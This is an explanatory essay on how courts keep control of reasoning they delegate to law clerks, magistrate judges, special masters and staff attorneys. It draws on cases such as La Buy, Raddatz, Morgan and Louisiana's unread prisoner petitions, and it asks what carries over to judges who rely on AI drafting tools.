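# How courts control reasoning they delegate to clerks and experts, and what carries over to AI

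## What judges delegate and what it means to keep the decision

In common-law systems such as those of the United States and England, a judge who decides a contested case usually gives written reasons and signs them. Other people research the law, summarise the evidence, recommend a result and often write the text that the judge issues. The law still treats the decision as the judge's alone, so courts have had to work out how a judge can delegate much of the reasoning and still be the person who decides. Anyone who relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) system for analysis now faces the same problem.

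Judges were criticised for wanting clerks before they had them. In 1850, when Congress considered a proposal to give the nine justices of the US Supreme Court one clerk to share, a representative from Ohio scoffed that they wanted "auxiliary brains, to do their thinking". *Inside Judicial Chambers* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2008) recounts this objection and the later growth of clerkships. Congress authorised stenographic clerks for the justices in 1886 and law clerks in 1919. Federal trial judges got law clerks in 1936, at first no more than 35 for the whole country. About seventy years later, federal trial judges employed 2,075 full-time law clerks.

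### Who does the work, and who sees it

Here, a delegate is anyone or anything that does part of the reasoning for a judge. Delegates differ in what they give the judge and in who else can read it.

| Delegate | What the judge receives | Who else normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Law clerk: a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who works for one judge | Research, a summary of the case (a "bench memo"), draft orders and opinions | Nobody outside the judge's chambers |
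| Staff attorney: a lawyer who works for the court as a whole | Advice on which appeals need oral argument, draft dispositions | The court's judges and staff |
| Magistrate judge: a US judicial officer without life tenure | Proposed findings and a recommended result on motions that could end a case | All parties |
| Special master: a person whom the court appoints to find facts or manage part of a case | A report | The parties |
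| Neutral expert: a specialist whom the court, not a party, appoints | A report or testimony | The parties, who can question the expert |
| Assessor: a specialist who sits with or advises the judge | Advice, sometimes a written report | The parties see a pre-trial report; spoken advice may stay with the judge |
| A party's lawyer | Proposed orders, findings of fact and conclusions of law | Usually the other side |
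| AI tool | Summaries, research, draft text | Nobody, unless the judge discloses it |

The last column matters because people with something at stake are good at finding mistakes. Under *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure § 636* (GovInfo edition), a magistrate judge files proposed findings with the court, and every party gets a copy. The parties have fourteen days to object, and the district judge must decide afresh (*de novo*) any part a party objects to. The parties don't see a clerk's memo. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, which trains US federal judges and their staff, requires clerks to keep complete confidentiality, including about the judge's instructions and private assessment of a case. A party who lost because the memo misdescribed a deposition therefore cannot object to the memo.

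Assessors fall somewhere in between. Under rule 35.15 of the Civil Procedure Rules for England and Wales, the court sends the parties a copy of any report an assessor prepares before trial, and they may use it at trial. An assessor who only sits beside the judge may leave the parties nothing to read. The judge in *Balcombe Group Plc v London Development Agency* recalled a 1990 construction case in which two assessors sat, wrote no reports and had an influence "not obviously discernible" in the judgment. In 2025 the courts were still considering whether transparency required disclosure of an assessor's advice, a question raised by a tenant facing eviction (Screeche-Powell, *Possession proceedings and disclosing advice of court-appointed assessors*).

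### One motion, from filing to signature

In an invented but ordinary case, a warehouse worker sues her employer in a US federal court, alleging that her manager fired her for reporting a safety problem. After the two sides exchange evidence, the employer moves for summary judgment, which means asking the judge to end the case without a trial because no important fact is genuinely in dispute. The employer argues that the manager did not know about her report when he fired her.

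The employer's lawyer files a brief, exhibits and perhaps a proposed order, which is a draft of the ruling the lawyer is requesting. *More Courts Should Ask Litigants To Provide Proposed Orders* (2025), a column in the legal trade publication Above the Law, describes a jurisdiction where every motion must include a proposed order in Word format so that the judge can edit it before signing.

The worker's lawyer files a response, and a law clerk reads both sides. The Federal Judicial Center warns clerks that the parties' versions of the facts are almost always incomplete or slanted, and tells them to check each version against the exhibits and sworn statements. The clerk then writes a memo with a recommended result, the main arguments, the legal standard, the reasons for the recommendation and the facts, with a source for each disputed fact. Some judges also want a draft order that follows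 the recommendation. In memos that prepare a judge for oral argument, however, some judges want no views from the clerk.

The judge may instead refer the motion to a magistrate judge and rule later on the recommendation. Even then, a clerk often drafts the ruling. In 2006, Peppers and colleagues mailed a survey to about 956 federal trial judges, and 311, about a third, replied. Of those who replied, 97% had clerks draft memoranda and orders on motions that can end a case, and 60% had clerks draft the orders on magistrate judges' recommendations. The survey is good evidence that clerks draft rulings, but it provides very little evidence about who decides the outcome, because it did not ask whether the judge had done so before the clerk began to write. The researchers assume that in many instances the clerk had specific instructions.

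If the judge hears argument and rules on the spot, the winning lawyer may have to put the spoken ruling into a written order. That lawyer naturally prefers wording that helps the client, and the two sides can leave the same hearing with different ideas of what the judge ordered, as another column in Above the Law observes. As a safeguard, the losing lawyer usually signs the order to confirm that it matches the ruling, and a law clerk then checks it again. If the judge takes time to consider the motion, the judge and clerk write the opinion together. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which the clerk writes an outline, the judge comments on it and the clerk then prepares a draft. Someone checks the citations, the judge signs, and the court's administrative office enters the ruling on the record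 and notifies the lawyers.

The claim that the manager did not know has now gone from a brief into a memo, an outline, a draft and a signed opinion. Everyone who handled it could have checked it against the manager's deposition, but everyone after the first person had some reason to suppose that somebody already had.

### Writing, choosing, understanding and answering

Writing an opinion, choosing the outcome, understanding the reasons and answering for the result are separate tasks. In practice, the judge who signs the opinion does not always do all four, although the signature suggests that one person does.

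Who wrote the words of an opinion is the weakest guide to what else the judge delegated. Milton Shadur, a federal trial judge in Chicago, publicly thanked his clerks for their drafts in a tiny fraction of his roughly 11,000 opinions. *Law Clerks* (Dane 2020), an essay by a law professor who once clerked at the Supreme Court, quotes Shadur as insisting that he reworked every draft word by word and read every authority cited in it. By that account, he fully understood the reasons his clerks had drafted. A judge could also write every sentence of an opinion while paraphrasing an expert whose analysis the judge cannot follow.

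A judge can choose the outcome and still leave the choice of reasons to a clerk. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case tells the clerk only that the employer wins. The clerk could write that this manager knew nothing, which would settle this lawsuit, or that the law never protects complaints made inside a company, which other employers would quote against other workers. The political scientist Todd Peppers, whom Dane cites, makes the same point about the Supreme Court, where a justice may decide who wins while a clerk chooses between a narrow jurisdictional ground and a complex doctrinal test.

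The judge remains responsible for the result, whatever happened in chambers. The Federal Judicial Center passes on one judge's remark to new clerks: "The commission from the President issues to me, not my law clerk." That would be true even if the judge had signed without reading.

It is not obvious why clerks drafting opinions should trouble people, since presidents openly employ speechwriters and legislators leave the drafting of statutes to professionals. Dane suggests that a statute carries out a political choice, which a legislator can make without drafting the text, whereas an opinion is supposed to be the judge's legal reasoning. Clerks also have the same training as judges, so they don't supply expertise that judges lack. Dane admits that he has overdrawn the contrast, since opinions are partly justifications that judges assemble after making up their minds, and he declines to say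 whether clerks should draft. Molloy quotes the lawyer John Kester, for whom a clerk should assist in "a decisional process that is truly the judge's", but also cites a defence of the judge as a chief executive who edits what clerks write. These views differ mostly over who should do the writing, and on either view a judge who edits a clerk's draft must understand the reasons in it.

### Formal and real authority

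The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe this gap as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Real authority depends on who has the relevant information. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

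In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. At the start all the projects look alike, and since at least one would be very bad for each of them, neither wants to pick blind. Each then puts effort into finding out. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

- The superior knows, and picks the project she likes best. The probability is *E*.
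- The superior does not know but the subordinate does, and she accepts his recommendation. The probability is (1 − *E*)*e*.
- Neither knows, and nothing happens. The probability is (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

Suppose a busy superior has *E* = 0.1 and a diligent subordinate has *e* = 0.9. The superior makes a real choice 10% of the time, and nothing happens 9% of the time. The subordinate effectively decides the remaining 81% (0.9 × 0.9), even though he has no formal power. Aghion and Tirole call it rubber-stamping when the superior approves his proposal without examining it. This is sensible rather than lazy, because she knows so little that his recommendation is a better bet than her own guess.

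How much this harms the superior depends on how closely her aims match the subordinate's. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α, the congruence parameter, be the fraction of *B* that she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite instead. Before subtracting the disutility of her effort, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. This is 0.91*B* if their aims coincide (α = 1) and 0.505*B* if α is 0.5. The subordinate decides 81% of the time in both cases, so shared aims make his control harmless to her but do not reduce it.

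They also weaken her motive to check. In the model, the superior's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With *e* at 0.9, that is 0.55*B* when α is 0.5 and 0.1*B* when α is 1, so a superior who can trust her subordinate completely has less than a fifth as much to gain from investigating further. Overload and urgency also weaken her motive. Aghion and Tirole show that when the deadline is close enough and their aims are similar enough, the superior's best policy is to approve without checking.

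The model fits courts loosely in places. An uninformed judge cannot do nothing, because the motion needs a ruling, and judges usually know something about a case rather than everything or nothing. The 81% is an illustration, not an estimate for any court. Still, the congruence parameter explains much of why judges can treat their delegates so differently. The winning party's lawyer openly pursues a client's aims, whereas a clerk mostly wants what the judge wants, although the Federal Judicial Center warns clerks with strong convictions against skewing their research towards the result they favour.

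A more serious gap is that the model assumes a subordinate who either knows the answer or admits that he does not. Real delegates can be wrong without realizing it. A clerk who shares all of the judge's aims can still miss a page of a deposition.

One way to tell who held real authority in a particular case is to count how often the superior overrules the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole mention this measure but note that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. A clerk who has learned to write exactly what the judge would have written is never overruled, and neither is a clerk whose work the judge never reads. The override rate is zero for both, although the second clerk has far more real authority.

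A better test is whether the outcome or the reasons would have changed had the delegate been wrong. If the error would have passed into the ruling, the delegate held real authority on that point, whoever signed. If the judge would have caught the error and ruled as if it had not been made, the judge kept the decision. Suppose a manager admits on page 47 of his deposition that he heard about a worker's safety report the day before he fired her, and the clerk's memo omits this. A judge who reads the deposition refuses summary judgment, while one who reads only the memo grants it, even though the two might have signed identical opinions in every earlier case.

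A judge can be in control of one point in a decision and not another. The same judge may be in full control of the legal standard, having applied it two hundred times, but depend entirely on the clerk for what the witnesses said.

### Why courts publish reasons

Courts publish reasons so that the losing party knows why it lost and an appeal court has something definite to review. The Federal Judicial Center recommends short, separately numbered findings of fact for both purposes. Published reasons also guide people in later disputes, and writing them out can expose an argument that does not work. Showing who did the thinking is not the main purpose of publishing reasons.

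Most of this still holds when someone other than the judge writes the opinion. An appeal court can correct a bad legal argument without knowing who wrote it, and by convention, as Dane explains, lawyers interpret an opinion without looking into how it came about. But the discipline of writing falls on whoever does the writing, so a judge who delegates it gets less of that discipline. Delegation also causes a problem over a judge's career, because lawyers read a judge's signed opinions as the work of a single mind, sometimes over decades. In a 2014 case about religious exemptions for companies, the Supreme Court's justices argued over what their late colleague William Brennan had thought about businesses run for profit, setting an opinion of his from 1987 against one from 1961. That kind of reading makes sense only if both opinions contained Brennan's own reasoning.

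Much the same is true when an AI system drafts the reasons. The text can be clear and well organised whether or not the judge followed the argument, so its quality is poor evidence that anyone did. Above the Law raises the possibility that judges' AI-drafted opinions will contain fabricated authorities. If a signed opinion cites an invented case, the judge has failed the test on that point, because the delegate made an error and the judge didn't catch it. Reading every cited authority, as Shadur did, would have caught it.

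Better systems will make fewer such errors, but the model is a reason to doubt that this alone will put the judge back in charge. If *E* stays at 0.1, the superior and the delegate have the same aims, and the delegate knows the answer 99% of the time instead of 90%, the delegate's share of the decisions rises from 81% to about 89%. The superior's gain from checking drops from 0.1*B* to 0.01*B*.

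## Deciding what may be handed over and how much review is owed

A busy judge who trusts a delegate has little to gain from checking the delegate's work, so the law has to require checks the judge would otherwise skip. US law bars judges from delegating some tasks and sets how closely they must review the work they do delegate.

A judge who reviews a finding de novo, or afresh, gives the earlier answer no weight. Under clear-error review, the judge leaves a finding in place unless firmly convinced that it is wrong. Suppose a delegate finds that a manager did not know about a worker's safety report, but the judge reads the evidence and thinks the manager probably did. The judge must change the finding under de novo review but leave it in place under clear-error review, because thinking a finding is probably wrong is not the same as being firmly convinced.

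### Two antitrust cases in Chicago

In 1955 Walter La Buy, a federal trial judge in Chicago, was handling two antitrust lawsuits that were five years old. In the larger one, 87 owners of shoe repair shops accused manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers of fixing the price of repair supplies. La Buy had ruled on many motions, and the lawyers had questioned more than fifty witnesses under oath. When the plaintiffs estimated that the trial would take six weeks, he replied that he did not know when he could hold it. The next day, without being asked, he sent both cases to a special master, a practising lawyer who was to hear the evidence and report findings of fact and conclusions of law. All the parties objected. They asked the appeals court to order La Buy to take the cases back, and it did.

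The Supreme Court upheld that order in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs masters, then made such references "the exception and not the rule". La Buy argued that these cases were exceptional because his calendar was congested, the issues were complex and the trials would be long. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, rejected all three arguments. He reasoned that so many courts were congested that references would become the rule if congestion were enough. Complexity was a reason to have an experienced judge try the case instead of a temporary substitute, and length did not make the cases exceptional either. He called the orders "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". La Buy could have used a master for the detailed accounting of each plaintiff's losses, but only after the court had decided whether the defendants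 were liable. Four justices dissented because they thought the appeals court should have waited until the cases were over, but they did not defend the references.

La Buy knew these cases better than anyone he could have appointed, as Clark pointed out, so he was giving control to someone who knew less. He would also have found it hard to take that control back, because under the version of Rule 53 then in force, a judge sitting without a jury had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly erroneous. If the master had wrongly believed a witness about the price-fixing, the mistake would probably have stood.

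The rule-makers closed much of that gap in 2003. A judge must now decide de novo any objection to a master's findings of fact, unless the parties agree to a weaker review and the judge approves. A master may still hold trial proceedings in a case without a jury, but only if the parties consent, an exceptional condition warrants it, or the task is an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages.

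### From a magistrate judge's report to a ruling

The Court later approved delegation on a much larger scale. A federal trial court in California automatically sent every challenge to a denial of Social Security benefits to a magistrate (now called a magistrate judge). In one of these cases, a man named Weber wanted Medicare to reimburse him for his wife's medical bills. The government objected that the court was referring all these cases to masters without the exceptional condition that Rule 53 required.

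In *Mathews v. Weber* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection without dissent. The magistrate read a closed record and advised on a single question, whether substantial evidence supported the government's refusal to pay. The advice carried no presumptive weight, and the judge could follow it, ignore it or do the whole review again. The parties took part at every stage. In the Court's words, they "know precisely what recommendations the judge is receiving", which they don't when a law clerk writes the judge a memo.

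The California court could refer a whole category of cases, even though Judge La Buy had lost after referring only two. The difference was mainly how much the judge still had to decide when the work came back.

Later in 1976 Congress rewrote the statute on magistrates, 28 U.S.C. § 636(b)(1), to specify the review judges owe. Rule 72 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies the same scheme to civil cases.

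| What the judge hands over | What comes back | What review the judge owes |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pretrial matter, such as a dispute over which documents a party must produce | A magistrate judge's decision | Clear error on the facts; the decision must also not be contrary to law |
| A motion that could end a civil case, or one to exclude evidence from a criminal trial | Proposed findings and a recommendation | De novo, on the parts a party objects to |
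| The same motion, when nobody objects | Proposed findings and a recommendation | None under the statute; the notes to Rule 72 advise a check for clear error on the face of the record |
| Fact-finding by a special master | A report | De novo on objections, unless the parties agree to less |

Suppose the judge in the warehouse case refers the employer's motion for summary judgment to a magistrate judge, who recommends that the employer win because the manager did not know about the worker's report. The worker has fourteen days to object, and Rule 72 requires her objections to be specific. If she writes only that the recommendation is wrong, many judges will treat her as not having objected. If she points to page 47 of the manager's deposition, where he admits that he had heard about her report, the judge must decide afresh whether the facts about the manager's knowledge are in dispute. The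 employer may respond to her objections. The judge can then accept, reject or change the recommendation, take more evidence, or send the matter back with instructions.

If the worker's lawyer also misses page 47, or misses the deadline, the judge has no statutory duty to look. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court read the statute as requiring no review of any kind when neither party objects. It also allowed appeals courts to refuse to hear arguments from a party who had failed to object. The judge may still read the whole file, and some do. But a judge who adopts the report without reading the deposition breaks no rule. In that case, the magistrate judge has in effect decided what the manager knew.

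This relies mainly on the losing party to find the mistake, which is sensible when that party has a good lawyer, since nobody has a stronger reason to look for it. It is much less reliable when the party has no lawyer.

### Believing a witness the judge has not seen

A judge reviewing a magistrate judge's work can read exactly the same documents, but it is less obvious how that judge can decide afresh which of two witnesses is lying without watching either testify.

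The U.S. Supreme Court took up this question in *United States v. Raddatz* (1980). A grand jury had indicted Raddatz for unlawfully receiving a gun, and he had given federal agents conflicting accounts of where he got it. He asked the court to exclude those statements from his trial, testifying that the agents had promised to get the charge dismissed if he cooperated. The agents testified that they had made no such promise. A magistrate heard them all and believed the agents. Raddatz objected. The district judge read the transcript, the magistrate's recommendation and the parties' papers, heard the lawyers' arguments, and accepted the recommendation without hearing any witnesses. The court then convicted Raddatz and sentenced him to six months in prison, followed by four and a half years on probation.

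The justices upheld this procedure by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger began with the statute's wording, which calls for a de novo "determination". Congress had dropped an earlier draft that would have made the judge "hear" the disputed parts de novo. Burger also thought that holding a second hearing after every objection about credibility would defeat the purpose of relieving crowded courts.

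Raddatz also argued that due process entitled him to testify before the judge who ruled. Burger answered that less is at stake in a hearing about whether to exclude a confession than in a trial, because a defendant who loses the hearing can still try to persuade the jury that the confession is unreliable. He noted that the heads of government agencies regularly decide cases on testimony given to a hearing officer. The judge could also call the witnesses if the transcript left doubts. Burger concluded that Congress had not given judicial power to an official without life tenure, since the judge still made the final decision.

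Justice Potter Stewart replied that a de novo determination gives no weight to the earlier answer. The transcript contained two irreconcilable but equally plausible stories, and no other evidence was more trustworthy. A judge who had not watched the witnesses could reject Raddatz's story only by relying on the magistrate's impression of him. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the judge's only choices were "blindly to accept" the magistrate's view of who was truthful or "to flip a coin". He also argued that someone facing prison should be able to tell his story to the official who will judge it, whether or not this makes the ruling more accurate.

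Marshall would have required a second hearing only where the ruling depended on credibility and the written record could not settle it. Usually, he would have been satisfied if the judge had explained, based on an independent view of the facts, why a hearing was unnecessary. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with him about this, though he otherwise accepted the majority's reading of the statute.

The majority gave Marshall's argument some support in a footnote. It assumed that a judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's findings on credibility without hearing the witnesses, and said that doing so could raise "serious questions". Marshall asked why accepting the findings should be any different. If the transcript is too thin to show whether the magistrate was right, a judge who accepts his findings without hearing the witnesses must be deferring to the magistrate.

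Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority, had the best answer to this. He argued that Raddatz had already lost before a neutral official who saw the witnesses, and that the judge was a "backup" who gave him another chance, so striking down the procedure would take a protection away from him. This is a good argument that the procedure is accurate, but it does not show that the judge decided who was lying. If the magistrate had misread the agents' manner, the judge could not have found the error in the transcript, and it would have become part of the ruling.

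Lower courts have since turned the concern raised in the footnote into a rule. Judge Bea, writing for a federal appeals court, said it was well established in most circuits that a judge must hold a new hearing before departing from credibility findings that favour a criminal defendant. The judge can accept those findings after reading the record, without hearing the witnesses again.

This makes it hard to interpret figures on how often judges adopt magistrate judges' reports. The Court in *Mathews* counted 255,061 matters that about 500 magistrates disposed of in fiscal 1975, including 537 Social Security reviews, but it did not count how often judges refused a recommendation. Even a rate near 100% would not prove rubber-stamping, because the rules on credibility would push conscientious judges towards the same rate on those findings.

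### "The one who decides must hear"

Raddatz's lawyers took their main principle from a dispute over stockyard fees. In the early 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at a stockyard could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required him to hold a full hearing first. The agents sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or considering their evidence and arguments.

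In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court required the person who makes an order to be the one who considered the evidence. The Secretary of Agriculture's order was therefore invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary had not. The Secretary's statement that he had followed the procedure did not settle the matter, and the agents challenging the order could try to prove otherwise. The Court left open whether the Secretary could lawfully delegate the decision, but if he could, the assistant who had considered the evidence should also make the order.

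The Secretary could "hear" a case without attending the hearing. Marshall acknowledged in *Raddatz* that administrators may base their findings on a record an examiner compiled, but they do have to consider that record.

The agents then tried to find out whether the Secretary had done so. When the case went back to the trial court, he answered written questions, and he and several of his assistants testified. The trial court found the hearing adequate. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and declared the order void because the department's own officials had prepared the proposed findings and the agents had had no fair chance to see and answer them.

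The dispute continued, and the Secretary was questioned again, this time at length, about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan*, Justice Frankfurter (1941) rejected this kind of questioning. He wrote that a court could not examine a judge about how he reached a decision, and that it should show administrators the same respect.

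There are good reasons for that rule. Without it, every losing party would want to question the person who ruled, and officials would become wary of discussing cases frankly with their staff. The testimony might not be worth much either, since few officials would admit that they had signed something unread. But the 1936 decision made the validity of an order depend on whether a particular person had considered the evidence, and the 1941 decision stopped the losing side from asking that person. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, so a party needs good evidence of misconduct before it can question the official, even though that questioning is the most likely way to find such evidence.

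What remains is evidence from outside the decision-maker's head, such as dates, drafts, the minutes of meetings and staff who are willing to talk.

### Appeals that staff attorneys screen

Appeals courts handle many cases without a formal hearing, like the one that began *Morgan*, or a report the parties can read, like a magistrate judge's. Staff attorneys screen these appeals and often draft the rulings. Because they work for the whole court, there may be no judge who has instructed them or knows their work well.

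In the federal appeals courts, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure provides the main check. Before a court may skip oral argument, three judges must each have examined the briefs and the record, and all must agree that argument is unnecessary. But the parties do not see the staff attorney's memo or get fourteen days to object to it, so they cannot tell whether the judges examined the record or only the memo.

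Screening matters most to people who file without a lawyer, or *pro se*. Courts receive many weak petitions from *pro se* prisoners, who may have real claims but describe them badly. ProPublica's *Louisiana Judges Ignored Prisoners' Petitions Without Review*, a 2023 investigation by Anat Rubin, describes how courts often assign these petitions to clerks, who tend to recommend dismissal on technical grounds because they then don't have to work out the argument. A judge who reads only the recommendation will see a missed deadline or a missing document, and may never learn what the prisoner was trying to say.

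### Thirteen years of unread petitions in Louisiana

Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court in the suburbs of New Orleans, stopped reading such petitions altogether. State law required three judges to review each one, but at a meeting in February 1994, Judge Edward Dufresne proposed that he oversee them himself unless they were "special or unusual". The minutes cover the plan in two sentences.

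Dufresne's longtime clerk told ProPublica that choosing three judges for each of hundreds of petitions had become cumbersome. Yet the court had the lightest caseload of the state's five appeals courts. In the year before the meeting, it had received 235 criminal petitions from prisoners without lawyers, about one per working day for the whole court, while the appeals court that covers New Orleans had received 1,031. A former clerk said reading the petitions seemed pointless because the judges never planned to grant them.

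Jerrold Peterson, the court's staff director, handled the prisoners' petitions. He wrote fifteen standard rulings of a sentence or two, vague enough to fit almost any claim, and an assistant pasted them in. The few that granted anything did little more than give prisoners access to their transcripts. The rulings went out under the names of three judges. According to Peterson's own account, quoted at length in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schexnayder, 2019), a judge signed each ruling "without so much as a glance at the application". Two of the three judges did not know that a petition existed. The court usually finished within a day or two. It charged the local government $300 for each petition, when Louisiana courts generally charged $50, and collected at least $1.7 million.

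Sources disagree about how many petitions the court treated this way. ProPublica counted at least 5,000 from the court's records, while Overlawyered's *Scandal in Louisiana's criminal courts* (2008), a post on a legal blog, repeated a figure of about 2,400. At $300 each, $1.7 million would mean nearly 5,700 petitions, which favours the higher number, but the rate before 1994 would have produced only about 2,800 in twelve years.

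Prisoners had noticed something was wrong because their denials arrived within days, when other appeals courts took months, and the wording never changed. But each prisoner saw only a short ruling with three judges' names on it, and a properly considered denial can look the same.

The scheme came to light because Peterson fell out with the judges. In May 2007 they told him he was losing his job for trying to influence a case in favour of a defendant. The defendant's lawyer, Karla Baker, was a former colleague with whom he had had a relationship. Two days later he killed himself in his office. He had written to the judges, to the state commission that investigates judicial misconduct and to the *Times-Picayune*, the New Orleans newspaper, describing what the judges had done. The newspaper reported his death without mentioning the letter. The court went back to using three judges and did not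 tell the prisoners. They found out only because Baker eventually took copies of the minutes and the standard rulings to a former client in the state penitentiary. Within three months, 299 prisoners had petitioned the Louisiana Supreme Court.

Other evidence supports Peterson's letter, which one justice of that court, Catherine Kimball, dismissed as the allegations of a depressed court clerk. The minutes confirm that the judges had abandoned the three-judge rule, the list of standard rulings survives, and former employees told ProPublica that everyone in the courthouse knew. The evidence that Dufresne himself read nothing is weaker because it depends on the letter and the staff's memories.

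The prisoners asked for judges from outside the Fifth Circuit, but in October 2008 the Louisiana Supreme Court sent the petitions back to that court, which had offered to reconsider them to spare other judges the burden. Hiring retired judges would have cost $200,000. The new panels excluded the judges whose names were on the original rulings, but the new judges were still reviewing the conduct of close colleagues, and a finding of serious injustice could have exposed the court to lawsuits. Justice John Weimer dissented, arguing that judges from other appeals courts should hear the cases to avoid any appearance of impropriety.

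The state supreme court later sent back another 155 petitions, and the Fifth Circuit took three years to review all 454. Apart from about a dozen procedural mistakes, it found Peterson's denials correct. Nobody disciplined the judges, and Law360's *High Court Rebuff Highlights Post-Conviction Quagmire* reports that none of the original 299 prisoners won relief.

Nathan Brown's case is a reason to doubt the review, though nearly all the petitions may have been so weak that careful judges would have denied them too. Brown was serving 25 years for attempted aggravated rape, and he complained in his petition that his lawyer had never pressed for DNA testing. Under Peterson's system, the court rejected the petition in a week. On reconsideration, the new panel decided that leaving out DNA evidence was within the scope of trial strategy. Lawyers from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly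 convicted people, later had the victim's dress tested. The DNA belonged to another man, and Brown went free in 2014 after almost seventeen years. ProPublica found at least four other people who were exonerated after the court had denied their claims during the same period.

Louie Schexnayder was serving a life sentence for murder and had petitioned the court eleven times when he took the matter to the federal courts. A 1996 law, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, requires federal judges to defer to state courts' rulings on prisoners' claims in most circumstances. Schexnayder argued that the state courts had never fairly reviewed his claims, so there was nothing to defer to. A federal magistrate judge applied the usual deference and recommended against him. Schexnayder objected, but the district judge adopted the recommendation. In the appendix to his petition, the magistrate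 judge's report takes up 45 pages, the objections seven, and the order adopting the report one. The order's length does not show how much the district judge studied the case before adopting the report.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Schexnayder v. Vannoy*, in December 2019. In an accompanying statement, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that she did not dissent because Schexnayder, who had represented himself for parts of the case, had not clearly raised the point about deference in the appeals court. But she added that the way Louisiana had reviewed the petitions "raises serious due process concerns", and that she expected lower federal courts to consider how much deference the results deserved once a prisoner raised the question properly. ProPublica reports that the 454 prisoners have exhausted their appeals and can no longer raise the question. At least 170 of them were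 still in prison in 2023.

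## Deciding from a law clerk's draft

The Louisiana judges put their names to rulings on petitions they had never seen. A judge who works from a law clerk's draft is usually better able to check the reasoning, because the clerk works in the same office and the judge can consult the briefs and evidence. But no rule sets out how much of that material the judge must read, and the parties never see the draft, so each judge decides how to check it.

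### Dividing the work

A judge first has to choose whether to tell the clerk how the case should come out. In the warehouse case, the judge might read the briefs, decide that the employer should win and ask the clerk to write an opinion saying so. Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge in Chicago who wrote his own opinions, thought this could produce wrong results. The legal journalist David Lat retells Posner's example in his 2016 essay *How Should a Judge Be*. After the judges have voted, a clerk finds a problem that everyone missed. The clerk may be tempted to "paper over the problem", partly because it shows that his earlier memo was wrong and partly because he thinks his job is to defend the outcome his judge voted for. A clerk who finds page 47 of the manager's deposition after the judge has decided has both motives for leaving it out.

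If the judge gives no direction, the clerk decides first and the judge starts from the clerk's answer. A columnist in Above the Law objects that the judge then sees the dispute through the clerk's framing. Still, many or even most federal trial judges probably work this way, Lat writes in *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks*, a 2026 column based partly on interviews with former clerks. He thinks judges' caseloads are too heavy for them to study a case closely both before the clerk starts and after the clerk finishes.

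A clerk who does not know the judge's view at least cannot tailor a draft to it. While working on *Cruzan*, a 1990 Supreme Court case about withdrawing life support, a clerk told Justice Harry Blackmun that she "did not really know" his views. The historian David Garrow called this extraordinary and was also struck by how forcefully clerks pressed their opinions on Blackmun. *Garrow on Blackmun and Law Clerks* (2005), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, replies that a judge is wise to encourage forceful clerks.

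A judge could avoid both problems by reading the briefs first, noting a tentative view and keeping it from the clerk until the clerk has made a recommendation. This would use up time that judges hire clerks to save.

The judge must also choose whether to ask for a memo or a full draft. A good memo gives the arguments on both sides and leaves the judge to work out the reasons for the decision. A draft already contains reasons, and Posner argued that judges who edit drafts often keep the clerk's authorities, organisation and wording.

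Judges then differ in what they do with the draft. Diane Sykes, an appeals judge in Chicago, estimates that 60% or 75% of the words in her precedential opinions are her own, but she edits routine rulings lightly. Beverly Martin, then an appeals judge in Atlanta, described meeting with the clerk to ask questions about the draft. If she did not understand something, the clerk taught her until she did, often over several meetings, and between meetings she read the cases and parts of the record. Counting the words she changed would leave out most of this checking, including the reading between meetings, which could lead her to page 47.

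Finally, the judge can ask a second clerk to check the first one's work, but not every judge does. In Reason's *Judge Ross Should Have Been Punished For Abdicating Her Judicial Power*, the law professor Josh Blackman recalls that his judge's two clerks split the cases, one taking the odd-numbered ones and the other the even. Blackman once spent more than a month on an opinion about a new legal issue in a commercial dispute, and recommended summary judgment on it. The judge read the draft and issued it. The losing side then pointed out that the claim was not in the complaint, so the other side had lost the right to raise it. The judge calmly had Blackman take that part out.

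The draft may have been well argued, and careful editing would not have revealed the mistake. Finding it required comparing the draft with the complaint, which Blackman infers the judge had not read. In an appeals court, at least two other judges and their clerks would have had a chance to notice the mistake, but a federal trial judge usually rules alone.

### Judges who write and judges who manage

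Mitu Gulati, a law professor, and Posner interviewed 75 federal appeals judges about how they manage their staff. As Lat summarises their findings, judges follow three models. In the standard one, the editing judge tells a clerk the outcome, gives some guidance and edits the clerk's draft. The authoring judge writes the first draft and has clerks research and criticise it. The delegating judge also edits clerks' drafts, but puts a junior manager, often a long-serving clerk, in charge of part of the work.

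Judges who write their own opinions used to be more common. A 1976 study found that judges on the federal appeals court for the western states wrote most of their own opinions. In a 2013 survey, 95% of the federal judges who responded assigned the drafting to clerks. The two judges best known for continuing to write their own, Posner and his colleague Frank Easterbrook, had both been full-time law professors. Only 6.7% of active appeals judges in 2014 had come straight from full-time law teaching, and most of the others had spent their careers editing what junior lawyers wrote.

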